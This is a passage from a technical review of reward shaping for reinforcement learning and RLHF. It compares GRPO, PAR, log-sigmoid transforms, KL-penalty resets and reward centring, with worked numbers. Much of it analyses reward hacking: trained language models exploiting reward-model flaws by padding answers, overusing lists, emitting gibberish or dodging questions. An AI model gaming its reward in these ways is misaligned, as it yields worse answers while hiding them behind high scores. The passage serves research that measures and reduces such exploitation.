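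Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate how much of the bonus survives. Suppose each response's reward is its quality plus its average distance from the other G−1 responses. If a response becomes more unusual and its own bonus rises by one unit, the bonuses of the others also rise by one unit in total. The group gains two units. But the mean of the others has risen by 1/(G−1), and RLOO subtracts that mean, so the response gets credit for only 1 − 1/(G−1). The share of the group's gain that reaches the update is

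(G−2) / (2(G−1)),

which is zero for two responses, a third for four and 43 per cent for eight. GRPO's group mean has the same effect on the direction of the update. A designer who wanted to credit only a response's own novelty would lose less, but in groups of two the bonus vanishes on either view.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions with the same spread of opinions as people in a given country. With two answers per question, GRPO shifted the model to the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Training without a group baseline instead lowered it to 0.13. Their method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, and lowered the error to 0.08. With eight answers per question, GRPO's error was still 0.18.

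On NoveltyBench, the original model gave 4.3 distinct answers in ten. After training in groups of two with a reward that multiplied quality by diversity, the GRPO model gave 2.7 and the Team-GRPO model gave 4.6. GRPO's individual answers scored higher, 9.0 against 8.5, because its updates ranked the two responses in each group by quality alone.

With a plain distance bonus, a larger coefficient can make up for the loss, except in groups of two, where no coefficient works. In groups of four, it must be three times as large. When the reward multiplies quality by distance, no coefficient makes up for the loss at any group size. In the groups of two, raising the diversity weight from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's answers more alike, because it strengthened the preference for the better response most in the pairs whose responses differed most.

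## Rewards that level off above a fixed reference

GRPO reinforces a reward hack less as the hack spreads, and it limits the advantage a response gets from scoring far above its group, but both are side effects of how it calculates advantages. Some researchers create diminishing returns deliberately, by transforming scores so that further increases above a reference response's score add less and less reward. Their reasoning is that a very high score is more likely to come from a flaw in the reward model than from real quality.

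### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what training should produce. They want a policy that answers as the original model would if it kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

p(y|x, good) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p(good|x,y),

where π₀ is the original model. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength β ends at a policy proportional to π₀e^{u/β}. With β = 1, the two match if u = log p(good|x,y). Other values of β make the selection stricter or looser.

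A reward model fitted to comparisons does not supply p(good|x,y), because its scores have no natural zero. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that as σ(r − r_ref), so the reward becomes

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 99 and 99.9 per cent. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response by ten. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

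The reference determines the score at which the reward begins to level off. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that".

Their experiments used Google's PaLM-2-XXS as the policy and a reward model with 220 million parameters, both small for the time. They trained the policy with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty, on conversations Anthropic had collected to compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. At every distance from the original model, both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model rated the policies trained on the transformed reward higher.

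The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts. Policies trained on raw scores increasingly formatted helpful answers as lists and answered sensitive questions by advising people to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. These reductions are useful evidence because they can be observed without relying on the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the proxy and could share its flaws.

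Neither part of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since the reference is the same for all responses to a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero on every prompt gave worse results than raw scores. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a reference of zero puts the responses to some prompts on the flat part of the curve from the start.

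The transform also changes how rewards combine when training adds several of them. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the references on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw scores have the same sum. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards is the log of the probability of beating the references on both measures. That probability is 81 per cent for the balanced response and 45 per cent for the other. A high score on one measure can no longer make up for a poor score on the other. In the experiments, this improved results even close to the original model, where there was little reward hacking to prevent.

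### Using the probability itself

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

r_PAR = (1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

where the M reference responses come from the model before reinforcement learning. They used ten references per prompt by default, but one worked about as well. The policy then maximises the reward model's own estimate of how often its responses beat those of the starting model.

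With one reference, PAR has a slope of σ(1 − σ) and the log-sigmoid has a slope of 1 − σ. The table shows how much the objective rises per point of raw score, for small gains.

| Score minus reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the log-sigmoid reward | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Slope of PAR | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

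Well above the reference, the log-sigmoid and PAR curves flatten at the same rate. Well below it, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so the policy gets nearly full credit for improving a very poor response. PAR is flat there too, so it gives the policy little incentive to improve such responses. This matters less at the start of training, when the policy's responses score about as well as the references.

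### The comparison under PPO

Fu and colleagues tested PAR against several alternatives on Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, using about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of held-out pairs. Three of the alternatives rescale the score r with statistics that follow the rewards seen so far:

- Running standardisation uses (r − μ)/s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation.
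- Clipping moves any score outside the range from μ − s to μ + s to the nearest end of that range.
- Min–max scaling uses (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), with the lowest and highest scores so far.

Three others change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and "Reg" penalises large scores during the reward model's training.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the large language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. All results are for the model after one pass through the training prompts.

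| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Mean length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 50.00% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.10% | 0.37% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardisation | 0.03% | 0.12% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min–max scaling | 66.98% | 70.93% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 53.79% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
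| PAR | 70.81% | 75.37% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| WARM | 60.67% | 63.17% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

The failures are obvious to a human reader. A model trained on the unshaped reward answered a user's request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. Another model, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised the beaches at length and gave no prices.

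With the unshaped, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards, the win rate began to fall once the proxy score reached about 6. The score never got that high with min–max scaling or PAR. PAR led min–max scaling by only 3.8 points, and each result apparently came from a single run. The gap widened in a second pass through the prompts, when the win rates of min–max scaling and WARM declined but PAR's did not.

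The practical benefit is smaller than the gaps in the table, because the table compares models at the end of training, after some had collapsed. A developer who checked the win rate regularly would have stopped the unshaped run before it declined, and PAR's advantage over that earlier model would be much smaller. Fu and colleagues describe the benefit as delaying reward hacking and leaving more time to stop training.

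PAR still gives an exploit more reward than an honest answer if the exploit scores higher. If an exploit scores 10 above the reference and an honest answer 2 above, their PAR rewards are nearly 1 and 0.88. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues list, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of producing the exploit rather than the honest answer by e^{0.119/0.005}, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. With raw scores, the factor would be e^{1600}. PAR therefore keeps the exploit rare at the optimum only if the starting model was already extremely unlikely to produce it.

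### Why one adaptive scaling worked

Running standardisation subtracts the mean of past rewards, μ, which rises as those rewards rise, and divides by their standard deviation, s. The reward does not level off, because each extra point of score still adds 1/s. Clipping imposes a ceiling at μ + s, but this ceiling rises with μ as the policy's scores improve.

Fu and colleagues attribute the success of min–max scaling to its bounds, since its values always lie between 0 and 1. But within the range of scores seen so far, min–max scaling is linear at any given moment. Standardisation is also linear, so the important difference is that min–max scaling divides by the full range of scores instead of their standard deviation.

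Dividing the reward by a larger number makes it smaller relative to the KL penalty. Suppose the scores have a running standard deviation of 2 and a running range of 20. With standardisation, a KL coefficient of 0.005 then has the same effect as 0.01 would on raw scores; with min–max scaling, it has the same effect as 0.1. PPO here also normalises the advantages over each batch, but they already include the KL penalty, so this doesn't change the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

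PAR's smaller rewards could explain much of its result. When Fu and colleagues kept the raw scores and raised the KL coefficient to 0.1, reward hacking fell considerably. It also fell when they capped all scores at 5. But PAR reached a higher win rate than the stronger KL penalty at a similar proxy score, so the shape of its curve also seems to help.

Capping the reward does not help if it levels off at too high a score. The log-sigmoid reward can never exceed zero, but the win rate of the policy trained on it still declined, perhaps because its reference was the 85th percentile instead of a typical response. Fu and colleagues also tried σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the score minus the reference. This curve is almost flat at the start and steepest 3 points above the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model, although the reward could not exceed 1.

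They also compared the reward model's estimated preference for the policy's responses with DeepSeek-V3's judgements. The two agreed fairly well until the estimate reached about 80 per cent, after which the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 dropped. An estimate of 80 per cent corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, nearly two thirds of its maximum. PAR therefore continues to reward higher scores well into the range where the estimate is unreliable.

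### A reference without the curve

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, take several fixed responses from the starting model and subtract their mean score from the raw score of each new response. This contrastive reward is unbounded and has the same optimal policy as the raw score.

Even so, they report better results than with ordinary PPO. On four test sets with Llama 7B, GPT-4 preferred the contrastive model's answer in 21 to 39 per cent of cases and the PPO model's in 11 to 18 per cent. It called the rest ties. When people judged the ties, the contrastive model led by 6 to 28 percentage points.

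These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that subtracting a reference changed nothing. One possible reason is that with the subtraction, the critic doesn't have to learn the typical score for each prompt, which could help in a short training run. Another is that Shen and colleagues also changed the scaling. Their PPO code normally divides rewards by a running standard deviation. They noticed that this divisor kept growing during training, so the rewards shrank and the policy learned more slowly. Removing the divisor improved performance.

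A growing divisor reduces the incentive to earn more reward by the same factor for every response at a given time. Late in training, the incentive to improve a mediocre answer has therefore shrunk by the same proportion as the incentive to improve one that already scores suspiciously high. PAR reduces the incentive only for responses that score far from the reference.

Shen and colleagues then multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the running mean of the raw scores to the running mean of the contrastive rewards. Early in training, the policy scores about as well as its references, so the mean contrastive reward is close to zero. With the formula as written, the ratio could become very large, or negative if the policy did slightly worse than the references.

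### Does a steadier critic explain the result?

Fu and colleagues think large rewards harm the critic. When rewards vary widely, the critic predicts them less accurately, which makes the advantages unreliable and the policy updates too aggressive. In their runs, the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR than with the unshaped reward.

That comparison is weak evidence because the loss is a squared error in units of reward. Making every reward ten times smaller would reduce the loss a hundredfold without improving the predictions. Running standardisation is a better test. It keeps the rewards on a scale of about 1, so the critic's targets are not large, but the policy still collapsed.

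The theory is also inconclusive. Fu and colleagues prove that with PAR the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1−γ)², but they trained with γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. The variance of the final reward alone is still at most ¼, because that reward lies between 0 and 1.

One version of the paper also claims, incorrectly, that the sigmoid gives the policy gradient the least variance of all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. Shifting the sigmoid far to the right, as in σ(z − 20), lowers the variance further by making nearly all rewards tiny. This also removes most of the signal, so low variance alone is no reason to choose a curve.

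### Other models and algorithms

On Llama3.1-8B, PPO with the unshaped reward began to exploit the reward model after about 1,600 steps and collapsed after 2,500, while training with PAR remained steady. On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR made little difference under PPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

They also tested GRPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that has a critic but no clip. The table gives approximate final win rates for the runs with clear figures.

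| Model and algorithm | Unshaped reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, A2C | 40% | 74% |
| Llama3.1-8B, GRPO | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 84% | 81% |

With A2C on Gemma2-9B, training on the unshaped reward reduced the win rate to zero. PAR prevented the collapse but improved the win rate only modestly. A model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model, did better.

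On Gemma2-2B, GRPO was stable with either reward. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation of rewards within each group. That explanation fits the work of Li and colleagues, where a cap on normalised advantages weakened the penalties. On Llama3.1-8B, however, the win rate under GRPO fell from 68 to 52 per cent despite normalisation, while the proxy reward kept rising. PAR reduced the decline but did not prevent it. DPO reached a win rate of about 74 per cent on the same model.

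The Llama results also suggest that the critic does not fully explain reward exploitation. The model exploited the reward under GRPO, which has no critic, but not under A2C, which has one.

### How group normalisation undoes the levelling-off

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel PAR's flattening, which makes PAR's small effect under GRPO unsurprising. This explanation rests on a calculation rather than an experiment. Suppose two responses score 4 and 5 points above a single reference. PAR turns these scores into 0.982 and 0.993, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.011. But in a group of two, normalisation gives advantages of −1 and +1 for any two different rewards, so the policy gets the same advantages from the PAR rewards as from the raw scores.

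In larger groups, part of the curve survives. The next table continues the calculation with four responses.

| Score minus reference | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| PAR reward, centred only | −0.011 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Advantage from raw scores, normalised | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Advantage from PAR, normalised | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

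The best response gets a smaller push than it would with raw scores, and the worst gets a larger one. The group still produces a full-sized update, even though all four responses are on the flat part of the curve. With centring alone, the update would almost vanish.

Raising all four scores by another 5 points would hardly change the last row. Far above the reference, PAR is close to 1 − e^{−z}, so adding a constant to every z multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The cancellation fails once the gaps are so small that the tiny constant GRPO adds to the divisor matters. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the default in the framework that *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* used, this would happen only when the lowest score was about 13 above the reference.

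In PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so when PAR flattens, the penalty outweighs further gains in score. This does not happen in GRPO, which adds the penalty after normalisation. A developer could preserve the levelling-off by centring the PAR rewards without dividing them by their standard deviation, or by dividing by the standard deviation of a batch that also contains prompts with responses near the reference.

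The same problem affects other shaped rewards, such as the small bonus in the dark-room experiment. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) also cites a study in which a continuous length penalty on wrong answers could make GRPO collapse.

### Why a bound matters when errors are heavy-tailed

A bound protects more reliably if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty may fail in that case. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that e^{tx} P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0.

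Their proof changes the policy very slightly. It raises the probability of a score above some threshold t to 1/t. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least 1 to the average score. The KL divergence this requires is roughly

(1/t) log( (1/t) / P(X > t) ),

where P(X > t) is the original probability. The next table works this out for a heavy tail with P(X > t) = 1/t³ and a light tail with P(X > t) = e^{−t}, including a small correction for the other responses. In each case the average score rises by about 1 or slightly more.

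| Threshold t | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, heavy tail | 0.37 | 0.013 | 0.00003 |
| KL divergence, light tail | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by producing an extremely overrated response one time in a million. The other responses stay as they were, so the true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. With the light tail, the same gain always requires some minimum KL divergence.

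If the reward is between 0 and 1, a policy cannot raise its average reward much through very rare responses. A response that appears once in a million times can add at most a millionth to the average. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a policy that stays very close to its reference cannot gain much.

The bound must apply to each score separately, as in PAR. If training instead applies it to the average score, a few enormous scores can raise the average to where the curve levels off, with almost no increase in KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that near-optimal policies then stay so close to the original model that they gain essentially no true reward.

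It is unclear whether current reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of its responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out sequences that the model overrates by more.

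Over-optimisation can happen without heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this was because the errors depended on quality. The collapse of Gemma2-2B could have the same cause. If so, PAR helped by reducing the incentive to seek high scores, rather than by ruling out rare extreme scores.

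### What the flat part costs

PAR levels off the reward for excellent answers as well as for exploits, because it cannot distinguish between them. Raising a response from 1 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.15 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011, even if the second improvement is just as real. If the starting model is weak, a competent answer may already be on the flat part of the curve, where the policy gains little reward for improving it.

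The curve also changes how the policy weighs risk. Suppose one way of answering always scores 3 above the reference, and another scores 1 or 7 above it with equal probability. The second has a higher average score (4 against 3) but a lower average PAR reward (0.87 against 0.95). The opposite happens below the reference. Always scoring 3 below it gives a PAR reward of 0.05, while an even chance of scoring 1 or 7 below gives 0.13 on average, so the gamble gets more reward despite its lower average score. With the log-sigmoid reward, the safer option has the higher average reward in both cases.

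Kwa and colleagues use the example of a stock-trading agent to show how bounding the reward can create a new flaw in the proxy. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. But changing the reward need not do harm. Kwa and colleagues cite Atari video games, where researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

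## Reference points that move with experience

PAR compares each response with reference responses from the starting model, which stay the same throughout training. If developers kept replacing these references with responses from the current policy, typical scores would stay close to the reference, where the reward curve is steepest, and the reward would never level off. Updating the reference policy in a KL penalty raises the same issue.

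### Resetting the reference policy

When the reference policy is fixed, each further step away from it adds a larger KL penalty than the last, so a penalty of weight β limits how far training moves the policy. If an exploit scores 2 points more than an honest answer and β is 1, training eventually multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the honest answer by e², or about 7.4. An exploit that starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent therefore ends at about 0.7 per cent.

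Some developers reset the reference to the current policy at intervals, which brings the cost of further drift back to zero. If every round runs to its optimum, the policy after n rounds is

πₙ(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^{n r(a)/β},

the same as after a single run with a penalty n times weaker.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exploit | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

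No single round moves the policy far from its reference, but nothing limits the total drift across rounds. Here an adapting reference gives further reward more weight, because it removes a penalty on drift that would otherwise have kept growing.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets reduced over-optimisation on a summarisation task, the opposite of what one would expect from the above. The researchers used Reddit posts and followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a stronger model of 8 billion parameters supplying the true reward. They trained the policies using GRPO with centring only. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned the penalty weight separately for each method. For the Pythia models, they tried weights of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to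 0.10 without. The table shows how often the stronger model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference policy | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference reset every 200 steps | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The formula can't explain this improvement. It predicts that five rounds with a weight of 0.3 lead to the same policy as one long run with a weight of 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these settings on Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Identical policies would have had identical true rewards, so at least one of the runs was not at the optimum that the formula describes. The researchers also kept the original reference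 and lowered the weight to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds, which has the same optimum as resetting every round. This worked better than a constant weight but not as well as resets.

### Flat regions and accurate scores

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to where training settles within each round. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, then when two nearly identical responses get very different proxy scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error, while on a flat peak small changes to the policy hardly affect its reward.

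In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and then shrank as training continued. As it shrank, the policy's reward became less sensitive to random changes in the policy's parameters, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Each new round thus started from a region where the scores were more reliable. The gradient kept shrinking after the reward had stopped rising, so it helped to continue each round past that point, which means resets need many more training steps.

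A more direct test penalises the squared length of the gradient itself, without a reference policy. The researchers ran this test on AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. They tuned each method and stopped runs early based on the win rate during training.

| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
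| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, which supports the idea that flatness matters. Resets beat the fixed reference only on the smallest model, by half a point. When the researchers repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different starting policies and reward models, resets won only once, with the most accurate reward model, where they were least needed.

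The theory assumes continuous, normally distributed actions, which a language model does not have. It also does not cover exploits in flat regions. A reward model that overrates long answers probably does so for many different wordings, so a policy could learn to pad its answers without ever reaching a sharp peak.

### Agents that get used to their rewards

In the studies so far, the reference point that adapts is the policy from which drift is measured. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents whose reward itself depends on what they have come to expect. Psychologists call the human version the hedonic treadmill. People whose lives improve soon get used to the change and feel about as happy as before. Dubey and colleagues wanted to know whether this tendency could be useful to a learner.

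Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The designer cares about the objective reward r but trains the agent on a subjective reward:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s,a)) + w₃(r − ρ).

The second term compares the reward with the agent's current estimate, which rises as the agent learns. The third compares it with a fixed aspiration level ρ, which the designer chooses.

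The agents lived in a walled 7 by 7 grid. Food gave a reward of 1 per step, poison gave −1, and some squares were very hard to leave. In the first environment, the agent could stay on the food after finding it. In the second, the simulation moved the agent to a random square after each visit to the food. In the third, the agent could stay, but the food changed corners every 1,250 steps. The researchers searched over the weights and aspiration levels and reported the best agent of each type. The table shows the average total objective reward.

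| Subjective reward | Food stays put | Agent moved after eating | Food changes corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,322 | 383 | 840 |
| Expectation term only | 1,447 | 385 | 1,483 |
| Aspiration term only | 2,097 | 772 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and aspiration | 2,067 | 757 | 2,846 |

The aspiration term helped in all three environments. Habituation, the expectation term, made a clear difference only when the food moved. In that environment, adding it to the aspiration term raised the total by 177, which is small compared with the standard deviations of more than 500.

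### What habituation changes

The expectation term does not make the agent tire of its food. If only this term is used, with weight w, collecting the terms in the update gives

Q ← Q + α(1+w) [ (w/(1+w)) r + (γ/(1+w)) max Q′ − Q ],

where α is the learning rate and max Q′ the best estimate in the next state. This is ordinary Q-learning with a smaller reward, a higher learning rate and a discount of γ/(1+w) instead of γ. With w = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the discount falls to 0.52.

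Under these settings, the subjective reward of an agent that stays on the food falls from 0.9 to about 0.01. The agent stays anyway, because its estimates for all the other squares are even lower. However, its trade-off between present and future reward changes. It would now take 1 unit immediately over 5 units three steps later, since 5 × 0.52³ is only about 0.7.

The same algebra explains why habituation helps when the food moves. Without habituation, the estimate for staying on the food approaches 100. Once the food is gone, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate by only 0.1 per cent per step, so it takes nearly 700 steps to halve. With habituation, the estimate approaches 0.99 and then falls by 9 per cent per step, so it halves in about seven.

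The aspiration term, by contrast, subtracts the same amount from every reward, so in a task without an end it does not affect which policy is best. It helps because the agents' estimates start at zero. An empty square gives a reward of −ρ times the weight, so its estimate soon drops below zero, and the agent moves on to squares it has not tried. Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, where an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 walked straight to the food at the far end while the others wandered back and forth. Starting an ordinary agent with high estimates for every square would have the same effect.

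If the aspiration level is too high, every outcome is disappointing, so the agent gives strongly negative estimates to all the squares it visits and can settle on a poor policy. With a level of −0.1, even an empty square counts as a success, and the agent will probably never find the food. The level that earned the most food left the agent moderately dissatisfied. Dubey and colleagues also report that when many options are nearly equal, agents that make such comparisons stay dissatisfied without improving. They relate this to people's endless wants, but acknowledge that their simulations greatly simplify happiness by treating it as subjective reward.

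As in the bandit studies, the extra exploration is an advantage only as long as the highest reward does not come from an exploit.

### Subtracting the average reward

An aspiration level could also follow the agent's own average reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, do this for continuing tasks, which have no end and in which the agent tries to earn as much as possible per step. They keep a running estimate of the average,

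R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄),

where β is now a step size, and train on R − R̄.

As the agent improves, its average reward rises, so a reward that was once above average may later fall below it. But at any moment the method subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change the differences between actions or the ranking of policies.

The benefit is numerical. For a discount γ close to 1, the value of a state is roughly

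v(s) ≈ r̄/(1−γ) + ṽ(s),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward and ṽ(s) shows how much better or worse than average the state is. Naik and colleagues use a loop of three states in which one transition pays 3 and the others nothing. At γ = 0.99, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centring reduces them to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the learner no longer has to find small differences between large numbers.

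They tested this on a queue where the agent accepts or rejects jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centring and 0.5 with it. Ordinary Q-learning got worse at such high discount factors, but the centred version did not. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved but hardly affected the centred version. In later tests on simulated robots, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centring increased reward per step by an average of 9 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm.

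If the estimated average is off by k, every value shifts by k/(1−γ), which slows learning but still leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Such errors arise when the data come from another policy. In one test, the policy under study earned 0.25 per step, but the running average settled at 0.5, the reward per step of the policy that produced the data. Naik and colleagues therefore also offer a version that updates the average with the critic's prediction error, and its estimate came much closer to 0.25.

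The guarantee fails in tasks that end. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the fastest route. The average reward is −1, so centring makes every step's reward zero and all routes equally good. A language model's response also ends. Subtracting a constant once per response doesn't change which policy is best, but subtracting a positive average at every token would penalise long answers. Reward centring therefore differs from the baseline in a policy gradient, which doesn't change the objective, whether or not the task ends.

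### Surprise as a goal

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a reference that differs from one goal to another. He considers agents that choose their own goals. An agent that simply maximised value would keep choosing the nearest goal it knows how to reach, over and over. He suggests that it should instead choose goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the surprises δ it expects on the way:

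U(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V(s) − V̂(s).

V is the value the agent would actually obtain, and V̂ is its current estimate, which must stay fixed during the calculation. The intermediate estimates cancel, as in the sum for ACTDE. Once the agent has learned what a goal is worth, V̂ equals V and the goal no longer attracts it.

Gershman notes that generalised advantage estimation with λ = 1 also estimates U. While the agent pursues a single goal, V̂ at the starting point is constant, so maximising U leads to the same behaviour as maximising V. The behaviour can differ when the agent chooses between goals, because each goal has its own V̂. Suppose a familiar goal is worth 10 and the agent knows it, while a new one is worth 4 but the agent expects only 1. The surprise U is 0 for the familiar goal and 3 for the new one, so the agent picks the new goal although it is worth less.

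An agent of this kind would never settle down to use what it has learned, so Gershman also considers a mixture with ordinary value:

V(s) − (1−m)V̂(s), with m between 0 and 1.

At m = 0.2, the familiar goal scores 2 and the new one 3.2. At m = 0.5, they score 5 and 3.5, and the agent returns to the familiar goal. The scores are equal at m = 1/3.

Gershman argues that such an agent would find it hard to deceive itself. If it declared every state rewarding, its estimates would catch up and the surprise would vanish. It could keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but it would then obtain less value. This protection weakens if a scorer has many flaws. Each exploit would stop producing surprise, and the agent would look for another, much as ACTDE could keep reinforcing new sentences about barns.

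Expecting to be surprised also poses a problem. If an agent can predict that a goal will turn out better than V̂, it could raise V̂ straight away. The agent therefore needs a separate way to predict where its estimates will improve. Gershman presents no experiments and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

Gershman does cite evidence from psychology. In a gambling task, people's momentary well-being depended strongly on recent prediction errors, and people often prefer rising payments even when the total is lower. Pigeons chose an option that paid half the time over one that always paid, provided that a coloured light told them the outcome in advance. Gershman explains the pigeons' choice by assuming that they underestimate the reward, and he explains why people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic tests by assuming that they are too optimistic. The theory can accommodate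 both findings, but neither is a strong test of it without independent measurements of what the pigeons and people expected.

### Drives with a set point

Hunger, unlike habituation and surprise, depends on how far the body is from the amount of energy it needs. Food is valuable as long as it brings the body closer to that amount. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin developed in 2014, applies this principle to rewards. In a simple version, the reward is the reduction in the squared distance from a set point. The table uses a set point of 10, a starting level of 4 and meals that each add 3.

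| | First meal | Second meal | Third meal | Fourth meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy before and after | 4 → 7 | 7 → 10 | 10 → 13 | 13 → 16 |
| Reward | 27 | 9 | −9 | −27 |

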